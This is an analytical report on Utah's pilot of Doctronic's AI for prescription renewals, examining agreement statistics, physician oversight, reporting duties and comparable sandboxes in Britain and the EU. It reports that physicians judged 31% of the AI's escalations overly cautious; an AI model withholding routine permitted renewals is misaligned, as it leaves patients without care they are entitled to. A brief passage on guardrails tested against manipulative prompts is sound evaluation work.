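Before Utah patients began using Doctronic's AI in January 2026, the main evidence that it could make clinical decisions came from the company. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits. All eight authors belonged to Doctronic's research group. In May 2026 the state published the first figures on renewals, covering five months of the pilot.

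### The 500 urgent-care visits

The visits took place in the first week of March 2025. Each patient first typed answers to the AI's questions, typically for about eight minutes, and the AI wrote a clinical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. A language model from OpenAI compared the two notes with their origin hidden. It rated the leading diagnoses as matching in 405 visits (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%). In 477 visits (95.4%), at least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's.

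A physician then reviewed the pairs of notes whose leading diagnoses differed. Hayat and colleagues report 97 such pairs, although 405 of the 500 pairs matched, which would leave 95. In 36 of them the two diagnoses were the same in substance; for example, the clinician wrote "viral infection" and the AI wrote "viral pharyngitis". The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, and could not decide in the other 17. The review was not blind, because the AI's notes were easy to recognise. If the 36 pairs count as matches, agreement on the leading diagnosis rises to about 88%.

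The larger problem is that Hayat and colleagues gave the clinicians the AI's note before each visit and let them use it in their own documentation. The agreement rates therefore show how often clinicians who already had the AI's answer reached a compatible one, which is likely more often than they would have without it.

"Compatible" is also a loose standard, because two notes could differ considerably and still meet it. The same language model rated how similarly a clinician would interpret the case from each note, and the average was only 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also excluded visits with incomplete transcripts, which may have removed some of the conversations that went badly.

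*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower agreement rate for a different system. At an urgent-care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, an AI questioned patients before physicians saw them online. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have looked at them. The AI and the physicians agreed in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%), according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025). An agreement rate means little without knowing how it was measured, and the systems, patients and definitions of agreement all differed here, so the gap does not show that Doctronic's AI was better.

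### Why urgent care does not test renewals

The most common complaints in Doctronic's study were acute sinusitis, influenza and acute bronchitis. In these cases, the patient has a new problem and the AI has to work out what it is. In a prescription renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the AI has to find out whether anything has changed since. An AI could be very good at recognising influenza and still fail to ask a patient on metformin about kidney problems.

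Errors also show up differently in viral infections and chronic conditions. Most people with a viral infection get better whatever treatment plan they are given. Different diagnoses also often lead to the same advice, which helps explain how the plans could match in 99.2% of visits when the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the Utah pilot covers chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and thyroid disease. A patient with one of these can feel well for years on the wrong dose.

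More than half of the patients in the study had at least two chronic conditions, so the AI had practice questioning people like those who ask for renewals. But Hayat and colleagues measured whether the AI and the clinician agreed about the urgent complaint. Their main measures all compare one note with another, and none covers what happened to the patient after the visit.

### Five months of renewals

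Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both reported the state's figures from the same data sheet. Physicians were still checking every request before anything went to a pharmacy. To make the published percentages easier to compare, the table applies them to 1,000 imaginary requests.

| What happened | Published share | Per 1,000 requests |
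|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information | 9% of recommended renewals | 65 |
| Neither the first nor a second physician found the renewal appropriate | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| The AI escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
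| The physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The state did not combine these into one rate, but the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). The rate rises to 89% if a second physician's approval of a disputed renewal counts as agreement.

Legion Health's AI must exceed 98% agreement to leave its first stage. Doctronic's AI would miss that threshold on all of these measures, the most favourable of which is 97%. Doctronic's own contract sets no agreement figure, so its AI did not fail a contractual test. Agreement should also be easier for Legion's AI to reach because its formulary is narrower.

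Neither news report gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall. If the state's figures covered only 100 requests, including 72 recommended renewals, the 91% agreement rate on those renewals would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 82% to 96%. For 250 requests the range would be 86% to 94%, and for 1,000 it would be 89% to 93%. These ranges assume that the cases are independent, but Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug. If the AI gets such a patient's history wrong, it may repeat the error in every renewal, so the true ranges are somewhat wider.

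By a rough estimate, the AI recognised 75% to 90% of the difficult cases, depending on which renewals count as misses. Physicians agreed with the AI that 193 of the 1,000 requests needed escalation, and they wanted more information about another 65 that it would have renewed. If all 65 count as misses, the AI caught 193 of 258 difficult cases, or 75%. If only the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted count, it caught 90%.

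Under either count, the physicians considered about a fifth or more of the requests not routine, which casts doubt on the state's description of renewals as "safe, routine requests". But the early users may not be typical. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warned of an unknown "self-selection bias", meaning that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in unmeasured ways. For instance, someone whose own doctor has refused a renewal has a good reason to try Doctronic.

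Missing laboratory results seem to have been a recurring difficulty. TechTarget reported that the AI escalated some cases because new laboratory work was needed, and that physicians wanted information such as confirmatory results before they would accept its renewals. Public Citizen had named overdue laboratory work as one reason why renewals need individual judgement, and the pilot's own physicians evidently agreed in some cases.

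### How a second reader turned 91% into 97%

When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. The state's 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The first physician accepted 91% of renewals, and the second accepted another 6%, siding with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

The published account mentions a second reading only for disputed renewals. A second opinion is a sensible way to find out whether the first physician was too strict, but the account doesn't show that anyone looked for cases in which the first physician was too lenient. This procedure can raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it.

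Suppose a second physician had also read the 655 renewals that the first one accepted, and had wanted more information in 5% of them, or 33. Both physicians would have accepted 622 of the AI's 720 renewals, or 86%. For the same AI decisions, the state could have reported 86% if both physicians had to agree, 91% if only the first one counted, or 97% if either was enough. The 5% is invented, but the state could easily measure the real figure by sending a random sample of accepted renewals to a second physician.

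The 97% also needs qualifying, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". If a first physician asks for a kidney test and a second finds the file sufficient, they may be answering different questions. It would be more useful to know what happened after the test result arrived and how often it changed the decision.

### The state's defence of the figures

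In slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah argued that physicians reviewing the pilot agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". If so, 91% agreement may be close to the best any prescriber could achieve.

The slides give no numbers for the claim that physicians disagree with each other as often as with the AI, but the May results make it plausible. The first physician disputed 65 of the AI's 720 renewals, and the second physician overruled the first in about 43 of those. The two physicians would also have disagreed 65 times if the second had objected to about 22 of the 655 renewals that the first accepted, or one in 30. That rate is easy to believe, but it is a guess, because a second physician may never have read those cases. It also covers only renewals, and the AI and the physicians disagreed far more often about escalations.

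The state also replies that Doctronic itself graded the disagreements at "generally mild risk levels". That grade means little where the physician wanted a missing test result, because nobody can judge the risk of a renewal without knowing what the test would have shown.

State officials have described the evidence with varying confidence. In April, they replied to the Medical Board's call for a suspension by writing that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care" (quoted in Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). At around the same time, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the pilot that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. In the memorandum of 6 May, officials went further and conceded that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized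 with confidence". The April statement is defensible if it describes the AI together with the physicians who approved every prescription, but it would be premature as a description of the AI alone.

### Later data and outside evaluation

The May figures appear to be the latest public ones. Perrone reported that, in July, Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Results from that stage would be more informative because the AI's decisions would reach patients without a physician's review.

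Legion has no results. On 2 December 2026, the company was still planning to launch its Utah pilot by the end of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). It had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas, but as an online psychiatric clinic, so that experience is little evidence of how its AI will handle renewals. The 98% threshold is therefore untested, and Legion may find it as hard to reach as Doctronic would have.

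The state has also begun an outside evaluation of Doctronic's pilot, though no findings appear to be public yet. The state's slides mention both an "independent 3rd party evaluation" and "third-party validation of reported data". The second could be much narrower, because an auditor can confirm that physicians accepted 91% of the AI's renewals without assessing whether they should have. The American College of Physicians wants more than such an audit, and urged the Medical Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "independently validated evidence" that they are safe, effective and equitable.

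### Did the physicians defer to the AI?

If automation bias leads the reviewing physicians to go along with the AI, the agreement rate rises although the AI is no better.

The effect could be large. Suppose physicians working alone would question 15% of the AI's renewals, but would drop 40% of those objections after seeing its recommendation. They would then question 9%, and the state would report 91% agreement, as it did. It would report the same figure if physicians working alone questioned 9% and never deferred to the AI. The published figures don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

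The two urgent-care studies cannot measure physicians' deference to the AI either, because neither had a comparison group that decided without its help. Hayat and colleagues gave every clinician the AI's note, and all the physicians in Zeltzer and colleagues' study could see the AI's recommendations if they wished.

Doctronic's reviewers rejected 31% of the AI's escalations as overly cautious, which is some evidence that they did not simply approve whatever the AI decided. But they overruled it more than three times as often when it held a prescription back as when it recommended one. These percentages could mean that the AI was too cautious, as the state believes. They could also mean that the reviewers leaned towards approving prescriptions, and so were too easy on the AI's renewals and too hard on its escalations.

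The Office could cheaply test whether physicians catch wrong approvals by adding invented patients to the review queue, each with a good reason to refuse the renewal and each marked as approved by the AI. The 91% would deserve considerable trust if physicians caught 48 out of 50, but very little if they caught 30. The test would put no real patient at risk, though the Office would have to tell the physicians that some cases were fictitious without telling them which.

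### Why the reviewers' employer matters

The May figures depend on the judgement of Doctronic's own physicians. According to Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, the company relied on outsourced physicians when it opened its telehealth clinic in January 2025. It found that they were used to treating one problem per visit, so it built its own practice to offer continuing care.

This may well improve the reviews. Physicians who see the AI's work every day learn how it tends to behave and are more likely to spot a recurring error. They are also used to thinking about chronic disease, while according to Doctronic the outsourced physicians were not.

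However, people who work with a system every day may come to share the assumptions built into it about which questions matter. Doctronic also writes that its clinic runs six to seven times more efficiently than a traditional practice and that it expects to reach ten times. If the physicians who check renewals work at a similar pace, they have little time to look for anything the AI left out. Both problems could arise without bad faith, and having an outside physician read a random sample of the same files would show whether they have affected the results.

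### Agreement is not the same as health

Agreement with a physician is useful evidence only if the physician is right, so a low agreement rate can make a good AI look poor. In the Cedars-Sinai study, the AI and the physicians agreed in only 56.8% of visits, but expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%, according to epocrates. The two were of equal quality in 67.9% of cases, and where they differed, the AI's recommendations were better about twice as often as the physicians' decisions.

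The AI and the physician can also agree on the wrong decision. Suppose a man's blood pressure has been too high for two years on a low dose of lisinopril. He feels fine, reports no side effects and has never missed a pill. The AI recommends another 90 days, and the physician, reading the same answers, agrees. The state would count this as a success, but the man needs a higher dose. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned of this harm, patients staying on "suboptimal therapy", and counting agreements between the AI and its reviewers would not reveal it.

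Some of his risk would be the same at an ordinary clinic that renewed the prescription without measuring his blood pressure. To find out whether the AI makes patients better or worse off, researchers would have to follow similar patients who renewed in the usual way and compare the two groups' blood pressure, hospital visits and gaps in treatment. According to the Office's memorandum, the pilot is tracking safety outcomes, cost, how promptly patients get their drugs and whether they keep taking them. But the Office wrote on its page about the pilot that it had no "robust evidence" of benefits yet. It had only anecdotes that the service was open at all hours and worked in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient.

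Pavelle's remark that repeat use is "off the charts" suggests that patients like the service. Their approval matters, but the man with high blood pressure would probably like the service too, so its popularity doesn't show that its clinical decisions are sound.

Gaps in treatment should be among the easier outcomes to measure. Doctronic already checks pharmacy records before each renewal, so it could count how many days patients went without their drugs before and after they joined. A fall in that number would support the state's main argument for the pilot. The Office would still need a comparison group, because people often sign up just after running out and would probably have found another way to get their pills anyway.

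The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists what stronger evidence for such systems requires, including tests at independent institutions, comparison with current practice, separate analysis of different patient groups, and "prospective silent deployment". In a silent deployment, the AI makes a decision about each real patient as the case comes in, but nobody acts on it. For renewals, a Utah clinic could let the AI question patients while its clinicians handled the same requests as usual. The clinicians would not need to work for Doctronic, and they could not defer to the AI because they would not see its answers. Researchers could then compare the decisions and look up what happened to the patients on whom they differed. Because clinicians would still make every prescribing decision, the state could have run such a test before it waived its licensing rules.

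## Who watches the pilots and who can stop them

Doctronic supplies most of what the state knows about its pilot. The company keeps the records, counts how often physicians agree with the AI, and chooses the sample cases it submits. The Office can end the pilot at any time, but it relies mostly on the company's information to learn that something is wrong.

### What Doctronic records and reports

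In the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, Doctronic promised to log every decision point so that reviewers could trace the AI's reasoning. It also promised to store no more patient data than care and quality assurance require. The contract does not set a minimum period for keeping the logs.

The logs stay with Doctronic. Each month the company sends the Office a report, which must contain:

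- the number of renewal requests the AI accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, with a separate agreement rate for each
- trends that Doctronic's in-house physicians have noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without identifying details
- information about complaints, along with "impact analyses" and "technology assessments", which the contract does not define

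The Office can ask for any other relevant information. It can also require less, because these duties apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing".

The excerpts are the only raw data on the list, but Doctronic chooses which cases they come from, and the contract sets no minimum number of cases. The Office could improve this with almost no extra work by asking for a list of the month's case numbers and choosing the cases itself.

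Nolla Health and Expect Fitness have to report more than Doctronic does. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published answers, companies in the care pathway pilots submit monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports, which track escalation rates and include logs of hard stops. Doctronic's contract does not require a hard-stop log.

### How the Office learns of harm

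Doctronic must report every complaint it receives and any adverse health outcome from an AI renewal that it "becomes aware" of, but it has no duty to look for harm.

Doctronic is most likely to hear of a problem at the patient's next renewal, when the AI asks about new medical events. Suppose a woman receives 90 days of a blood-pressure drug, faints in the third week and breaks her hip. If she returns in the twelfth week and mentions the fall, Doctronic learns of it nine weeks late. If the hospital has changed her drug, she may never return. The patients most harmed by a renewal are therefore among the least likely to appear in the reports. Doctronic could reduce this problem by messaging every patient a few weeks after a renewal and calling those who do not reply.

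Patients can also complain to the state, but only if they suspect that something is wrong with a renewal. The Office takes general concerns, the Division handles complaints about licensed practitioners, and the Division of Consumer Protection handles complaints about deceptive business practices.

The Utah Code's *Utah § 13-72-304* (2024) used to require companies to report certain incidents to the Office "immediately". That section was still in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2025) when Doctronic signed its contract, but legislators repealed it in 2026. Neither the amended act nor Doctronic's published contract now sets a deadline for reporting harm, though the Office can set one by rule. Companies in the care pathway pilots have 24 hours to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure.

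About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Office would also have received no report if a renewal had harmed a patient who never connected the harm to the renewal.

### What the public and outside evaluators can check

The Office publishes the signed agreements and has a section on its website for summaries of Doctronic's reports. Anyone can request further documents under Utah's public records law, although companies can claim protection for trade secrets. The Office must also give a legislative committee a public report on its findings and agreements before 30 November each year.

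The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its guidance that it expects companies to publish a report every quarter. The report should give the pilot's current phase and describe in general terms the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI. Doctronic's contract does not require such a report.

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, requires the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to audit every pilot regularly. The office writes on its sandbox page that it does "not take a company's word for what its product does" and that its audits are based on the company's reporting. These audits can't detect a harm that the company never recorded, although they can detect a miscounted agreement rate.

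Outside evaluators could help. Stevens reported that the state announced them with its new pilots in October 2026. According to the Office, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations review decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and stress-test the AI's guardrails. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, probably in part for this work.

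With the logs, an evaluator can recount the agreement rate and check that the AI asked about pregnancy before it prescribed an acne cream. But the evaluator cannot tell from anonymous logs alone whether a patient later went to hospital, or whether her clinic's record contained a diagnosis she never mentioned. Someone would have to link the logs to medical records before removing the names. A large health system could do this for its own patients, with suitable privacy protection, and would learn much more than an auditing firm could.

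Outside clinicians also review proposals before the state signs anything. TechBuzz News reported that they are unpaid volunteers who return feedback on a 20- to 50-page proposal within about a week. The Office keeps their names confidential, which lets them criticise a company freely but prevents the public from checking them for conflicts of interest. The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board mention about 40 new proposals, so the volunteers may have to read roughly 800 to 2,000 pages.

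### The power to change or end a pilot

If Doctronic fails to meet one of its obligations, the Office can demand a corrective plan. The contract sets no deadline for the plan. An inadequate plan voids the contract.

The Office can also act more quickly by adding requirements, since Doctronic must follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office". For example, the Office could order physicians to check every blood thinner renewal again. The Office's director can also amend the company's protocol in writing, but the parties must sign a new document to change the legal relief.

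The Office can terminate the contract at any time and for any reason, without a notice period. The contract has no provisions for patients who were relying on the service.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own AI renewal, by asking for a human | They must suspect a problem |
| Pharmacist | One prescription, by sending it back to a physician | They have little extra time to look for problems |
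| Reviewing physician | One renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | This works only during pre-issuance review |
| The Office | The whole pilot | It relies heavily on the company's reports |
| The Division | A new agreement, by refusing to sign | It cannot terminate an existing one |
| The Medical Board | Nothing | It can only advise |
| Doctronic | The whole pilot | It has a commercial reason to continue |

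Legislators could also end the pilot by changing the law. If the parties then failed to agree on new terms, the contract would end on the day the change took effect. The FDA might intervene, but it has signalled it does not plan to, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Should a number stop a pilot automatically?

Legion Health's AI must hand over a patient's case if she says she is suicidal, whatever else it has concluded, but Doctronic's contract has no comparable rule that would automatically stop the whole pilot. Even if physicians rejected a third of the AI's renewals or several patients were in hospital, the pilot would continue until the Office chose to act. In April 2026, the state assured the Medical Board that it could cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", but those benchmarks have no numerical values.

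The later agreements do not appear to have an automatic numerical cut-off either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's briefing on Legion gives the agreement rates the company needs to advance (98% and 99%), but no rate at which it must stop. The care pathway pilots come closer to an automatic cut-off, because any event that a company must report within 24 hours also restores full physician review.

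That rule suits rare, serious harm. It would not catch a gradual increase in moderate errors by the AI, and it depends on the company to recognise an event as severe.

A numerical rule could cover this. Suppose Doctronic's AI issues 1,000 renewals a month in phase three and physicians review 10% of them. If they found four or more serious errors in a month's sample, physicians would go back to reviewing renewals before they are issued. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the rule would trigger by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would have a 74% chance of triggering in the first month and a 93% chance of triggering within two months.

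The contract also allows Doctronic to review only 5% of renewals. With that smaller sample, the same rule would have a 24% chance of catching the change in the first month.

There is a good case for leaving termination to human judgement. People who take heart drugs sometimes have heart attacks, so a rule that ended a pilot after any hospitalisation could end a safe one. But returning to pre-issuance review is much less drastic. After a false alarm, patients could still renew their drugs, and physicians would have extra work for a few weeks.

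### The Medical Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Of the 11, eight were physicians and three were physician assistants.

Members of the Medical Board complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the launch, which their letter dates to 6 January 2026, the day of the state's announcement. The parties had finished signing the agreement more than ten weeks earlier, so the state had time to inform the board even after the terms were final. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share benchmark results with the board and described the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn.

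The Medical Board's best argument is that clinicians from outside the company needed to examine the plan before physician review ended, and preferably before the state signed the contract. Physician review protected patients in phase one, but the contract already provided for its removal. Board members later found questionable drugs on the formulary, which supports this argument.

The heads of the Office and the Division refused the next day. In their reply, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, they argued that the pilot was safe because a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. A suspension would therefore have interrupted the service and data collection while preventing little harm. They invited the Medical Board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists, but reminded it that its role was advisory.

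In a footnote, the officials also rebuked the members for acting outside a public meeting, which they wrote "sidesteps" the intent of Utah's open meetings law. The officials may have been right about the procedure, but they had negotiated the agreement without consulting the Medical Board.

A Doctronic spokesperson also defended the pilot, saying the company was "participating in the process as designed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

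The state had a better argument about suspension than the Medical Board, provided the reviewing physicians were exercising independent judgement. The board was more persuasive about consultation, and the state has largely accepted its argument by discussing later proposals with the board's AI working group.

On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the Medical Board on behalf of its 163,000 members, 1,827 of them in Utah. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until better evidence was available, but did not call for the pilot's suspension. It argued that agreement rates "standing alone" do not establish safety, and that the renewals physicians had rejected or queried were a reason to keep physicians involved.

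The college also asked for reports of near misses, errors caught before they cause harm. These would be especially useful in phase one, when a physician should catch most of the AI's dangerous mistakes. Doctronic's contract requires it to report agreement rates and harm, but it could report a near miss as just another disagreement.

The state also has a healthcare AI advisory group. Its members include Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who criticised Doctronic's liability terms, and Ryan Morley, a partner at the investment firm SpringTide Ventures. The working group and the advisory group can both raise problems before the state signs an agreement, but neither can stop a pilot.

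The dispute did not slow the programme for long. In October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

### Can one office promote and police the pilots?

The Medical Board's letter alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. The state replied that it had no financial interest in the outcome and did not promote any private company.

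There is no evidence of a financial interest, but the denial of promotion is harder to accept. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, in which its executive director, Margaret Woolley Busse, praised the Office for creating "a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI".

The act also creates the conflict by directing the Office both to encourage the "responsible deployment" of AI and to audit the companies that deploy it. The Office sometimes starts an application by approaching a company itself. The officials who negotiated an agreement must later decide whether it is failing, which could mean admitting their own mistake. The Division's consent is only a partial check because the Division and the Office belong to the same department. In 1974, the US Congress broke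 up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

In the Office's defence, its job is to find out whether the rules should change, and it can learn that from a failed pilot as well as from a successful one. The officials who negotiated the terms also know the product better than a new inspector would. They have acted against Doctronic's commercial interests by objecting to its liability disclaimers, removing two drugs from its formulary and lengthening phase one.

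This record is encouraging, but the Office has not yet faced the harder decision of whether to restore full physician review in a popular pilot that the state has publicly praised. Utah could reduce the conflict by letting the Medical Board or an outside evaluator order a temporary return to pre-issuance review, while the Office keeps the power to end the pilot.

### Did Doctronic's agreement end in October?

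Doctronic's initial 12-month term ended around 24 October 2026. To extend it, the company had to apply at least 30 days earlier, and the Office had to decide before the term expired.

The public record does not settle what happened. As late as 25 November, the Office's published answers mentioned no extension, new agreement or termination.

The contract was most likely extended, since Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running on 1 December. If it had ended in October, Doctronic would have had to give the Office a final report on harm, lawsuits and complaints by about 23 November. No such report appears to be public, but this is weak evidence of an extension because the contract does not require the Office to publish the report.

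If the agreement lapsed, the Division could again treat AI renewals as unlicensed practice. As long as physicians still approved every renewal, Doctronic could argue that the physicians were the prescribers and that it needed no special permission.

The pilot is probably still in phase one. Perrone reported that it was still in that phase in July, and the Office has not announced that any medication group has moved on. Patients may not be able to tell from the service itself which phase it is in, because the contract does not require the service to disclose whether a physician will check a renewal before it goes out.

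## Medical AI sandboxes in Britain, the European Union and other US states

Utah uses its agreements to change who may make a clinical decision, whereas regulators in Britain and the European Union mostly use sandboxes to develop ways to assess whether medical software is safe enough to sell. These sandboxes do not change the law on who may prescribe. In both places, software with a medical purpose generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must satisfy the device rules.

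### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024. Companies bring products that fit awkwardly into the existing rules, and agency staff help them design tests that might show what evidence a regulator should ask for. The Airlock does not waive any rules, so a company that finishes the programme still needs the same approval as any other manufacturer before selling its product.

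The tests do not affect patients' care either. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three types. In a simulation, clinicians, regulators, patients and the company discuss invented scenarios. In a virtual test, the company runs its product on controlled data. In what the agency calls real-world testing, the product runs in the setting it was built for, but it uses past or synthetic data and plays no part in decisions about patients. This is close to the silent deployment that Utah could have tried before it relaxed its licensing rules.

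The MHRA announced five technologies for the pilot of its AI Airlock, in which companies tested their products in virtual or simulated settings under MHRA supervision. The pilot closed in April 2025 after work on four products, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. The agency chose seven of 51 applications for the second phase, which finished in May 2026. Three of the seven successful applicants ran tests, and the other four only took part in workshops. The three did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so the Airlock shares one of the weaknesses of Doctronic's pilot.

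Tortus AI makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The software is meant only to document what happened, but in about 39% of real-world notes it produced text that may have gone beyond that purpose. With guardrails on, the figure fell to 20%. One guardrail, designed to stop users from manipulating the software, worked in the virtual test but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. Utah's outside evaluators could similarly misjudge how safe a prescribing AI is in real use if they test it mainly with hostile prompts, since most of its patients will be honest people who leave something out.

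Second, the MHRA concluded that manufacturers who rely on human review as a safeguard should monitor whether it stays effective. Tortus's software scored 98.9% for precision in real use, and workshop participants warned that people check a product less carefully once it is nearly always right. They suggested tracking how long reviewers spend on each output and how much they edit it. Utah does not require Doctronic to include review times in its monthly reports, although these would be an easy way to look for declining attention.

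The MHRA also found that using one language model to assess another's output is not enough on its own. Doctronic uses a second model to review every conversation, so this limitation matters more as its physicians review fewer cases.

DeepX Health, whose software triages possible skin cancers, raised the question closest to Utah's. It explored whether a regulator could agree in advance to a plan that reduces, in stages, how many of the AI's outputs clinicians confirm. The MHRA noted that removing a clinician's confirmation can change a device's risk, and even its legal classification, when the software stays the same. Utah treats that step as progress under an existing contract, whereas a British regulator might require a new assessment.

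So far the Airlock has produced advice but no new permissions. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance and policy changes. In a British call for evidence that received 761 responses, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent clinicians or patients in general.

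On 6 October 2026, the MHRA launched a third phase, which focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market. On 23 November, it launched a separate Airlock for AI in mental health with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies. According to the Health Research Authority's *Why we’re engaging with the AI Airlock*, AI tools in this field may interact directly with people in sensitive or high-risk situations. The mental health Airlock is still taking applications, so it has no results to compare with Legion Health's planned pilot.

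### The London sandbox

In June 2026, the MHRA launched London Region I, a sandbox in which up to ten manufacturers will deploy AI devices in "live clinical settings", according to the agency's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*. Horton reported in *MHRA launches London AI health sandbox to accelerate NHS adoption* (2026) that it should run until December 2028. Applications stay open until the agency has selected, assessed and deployed all ten devices, according to HTN's *MHRA AI regulatory sandbox for London calls for expressions of interest* (2026).

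The MHRA requires that nobody is yet marketing the device in the UK for the proposed purpose. Each device also needs an exceptional use authorisation, which lets a manufacturer supply a device that lacks the usual safety marking. According to the MHRA's *Exceptional Use Authorisation* guidance, the manufacturer is exempt in Great Britain from the essential requirements for devices and from the marking rules, but every other requirement still applies. A technical assessor and a clinician review each application before a senior official decides.

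The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence, explain which requirements the device fails to meet, and plan either to meet them or to withdraw the device. Once the device is authorised, the manufacturer reports monthly on supply, complaints, adverse events and progress towards certification. The authorisation is temporary and "not an alternative route to the UK market", so a company in London has to keep working towards ordinary approval while it uses the exemption. Doctronic has no such duty under its Utah contract, and Utah has no ordinary software licence for the company to seek.

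This exemption is an awkward fit for the sandbox. An applicant must normally show an immediate clinical need, and either that no certified alternative exists or that supplies are disrupted. These conditions suit a shortage of ventilators better than an app for preventing heart disease, although prevention is one of London's priorities. It is unclear how strictly the MHRA will apply the conditions.

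Unlike Utah, London also requires a health service provider, such as a hospital or a group of general practices, to choose the device before any patient encounters it. Under the MHRA's terms, the provider must assess the privacy risks, commit staff to deploying and evaluating the device, and describe how it governs AI. In Utah, Doctronic can recruit patients directly, without persuading any clinic to use its AI. A London provider may also hold the patient's medical record, so its clinicians would be better placed to notice a harm or a missed diagnosis. However, the MHRA's public terms do not set agreement rates or stages of autonomy, and they do not show that any of the ten devices will make decisions without a clinician.

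### The European Union's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox or take part in a joint one. In a sandbox, a company and a national authority agree a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the aim is for the product to comply with the law before it reaches the market.

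The main legal protection is against fines. Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers breaches of another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. A company testing medical software would therefore want its device regulator involved as well as the AI authority.

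The company remains liable for any damage the experiment does to others. The authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). When a company finishes, the authority gives it an exit report, which does not permit it to sell the product but can be used as evidence when it seeks approval.

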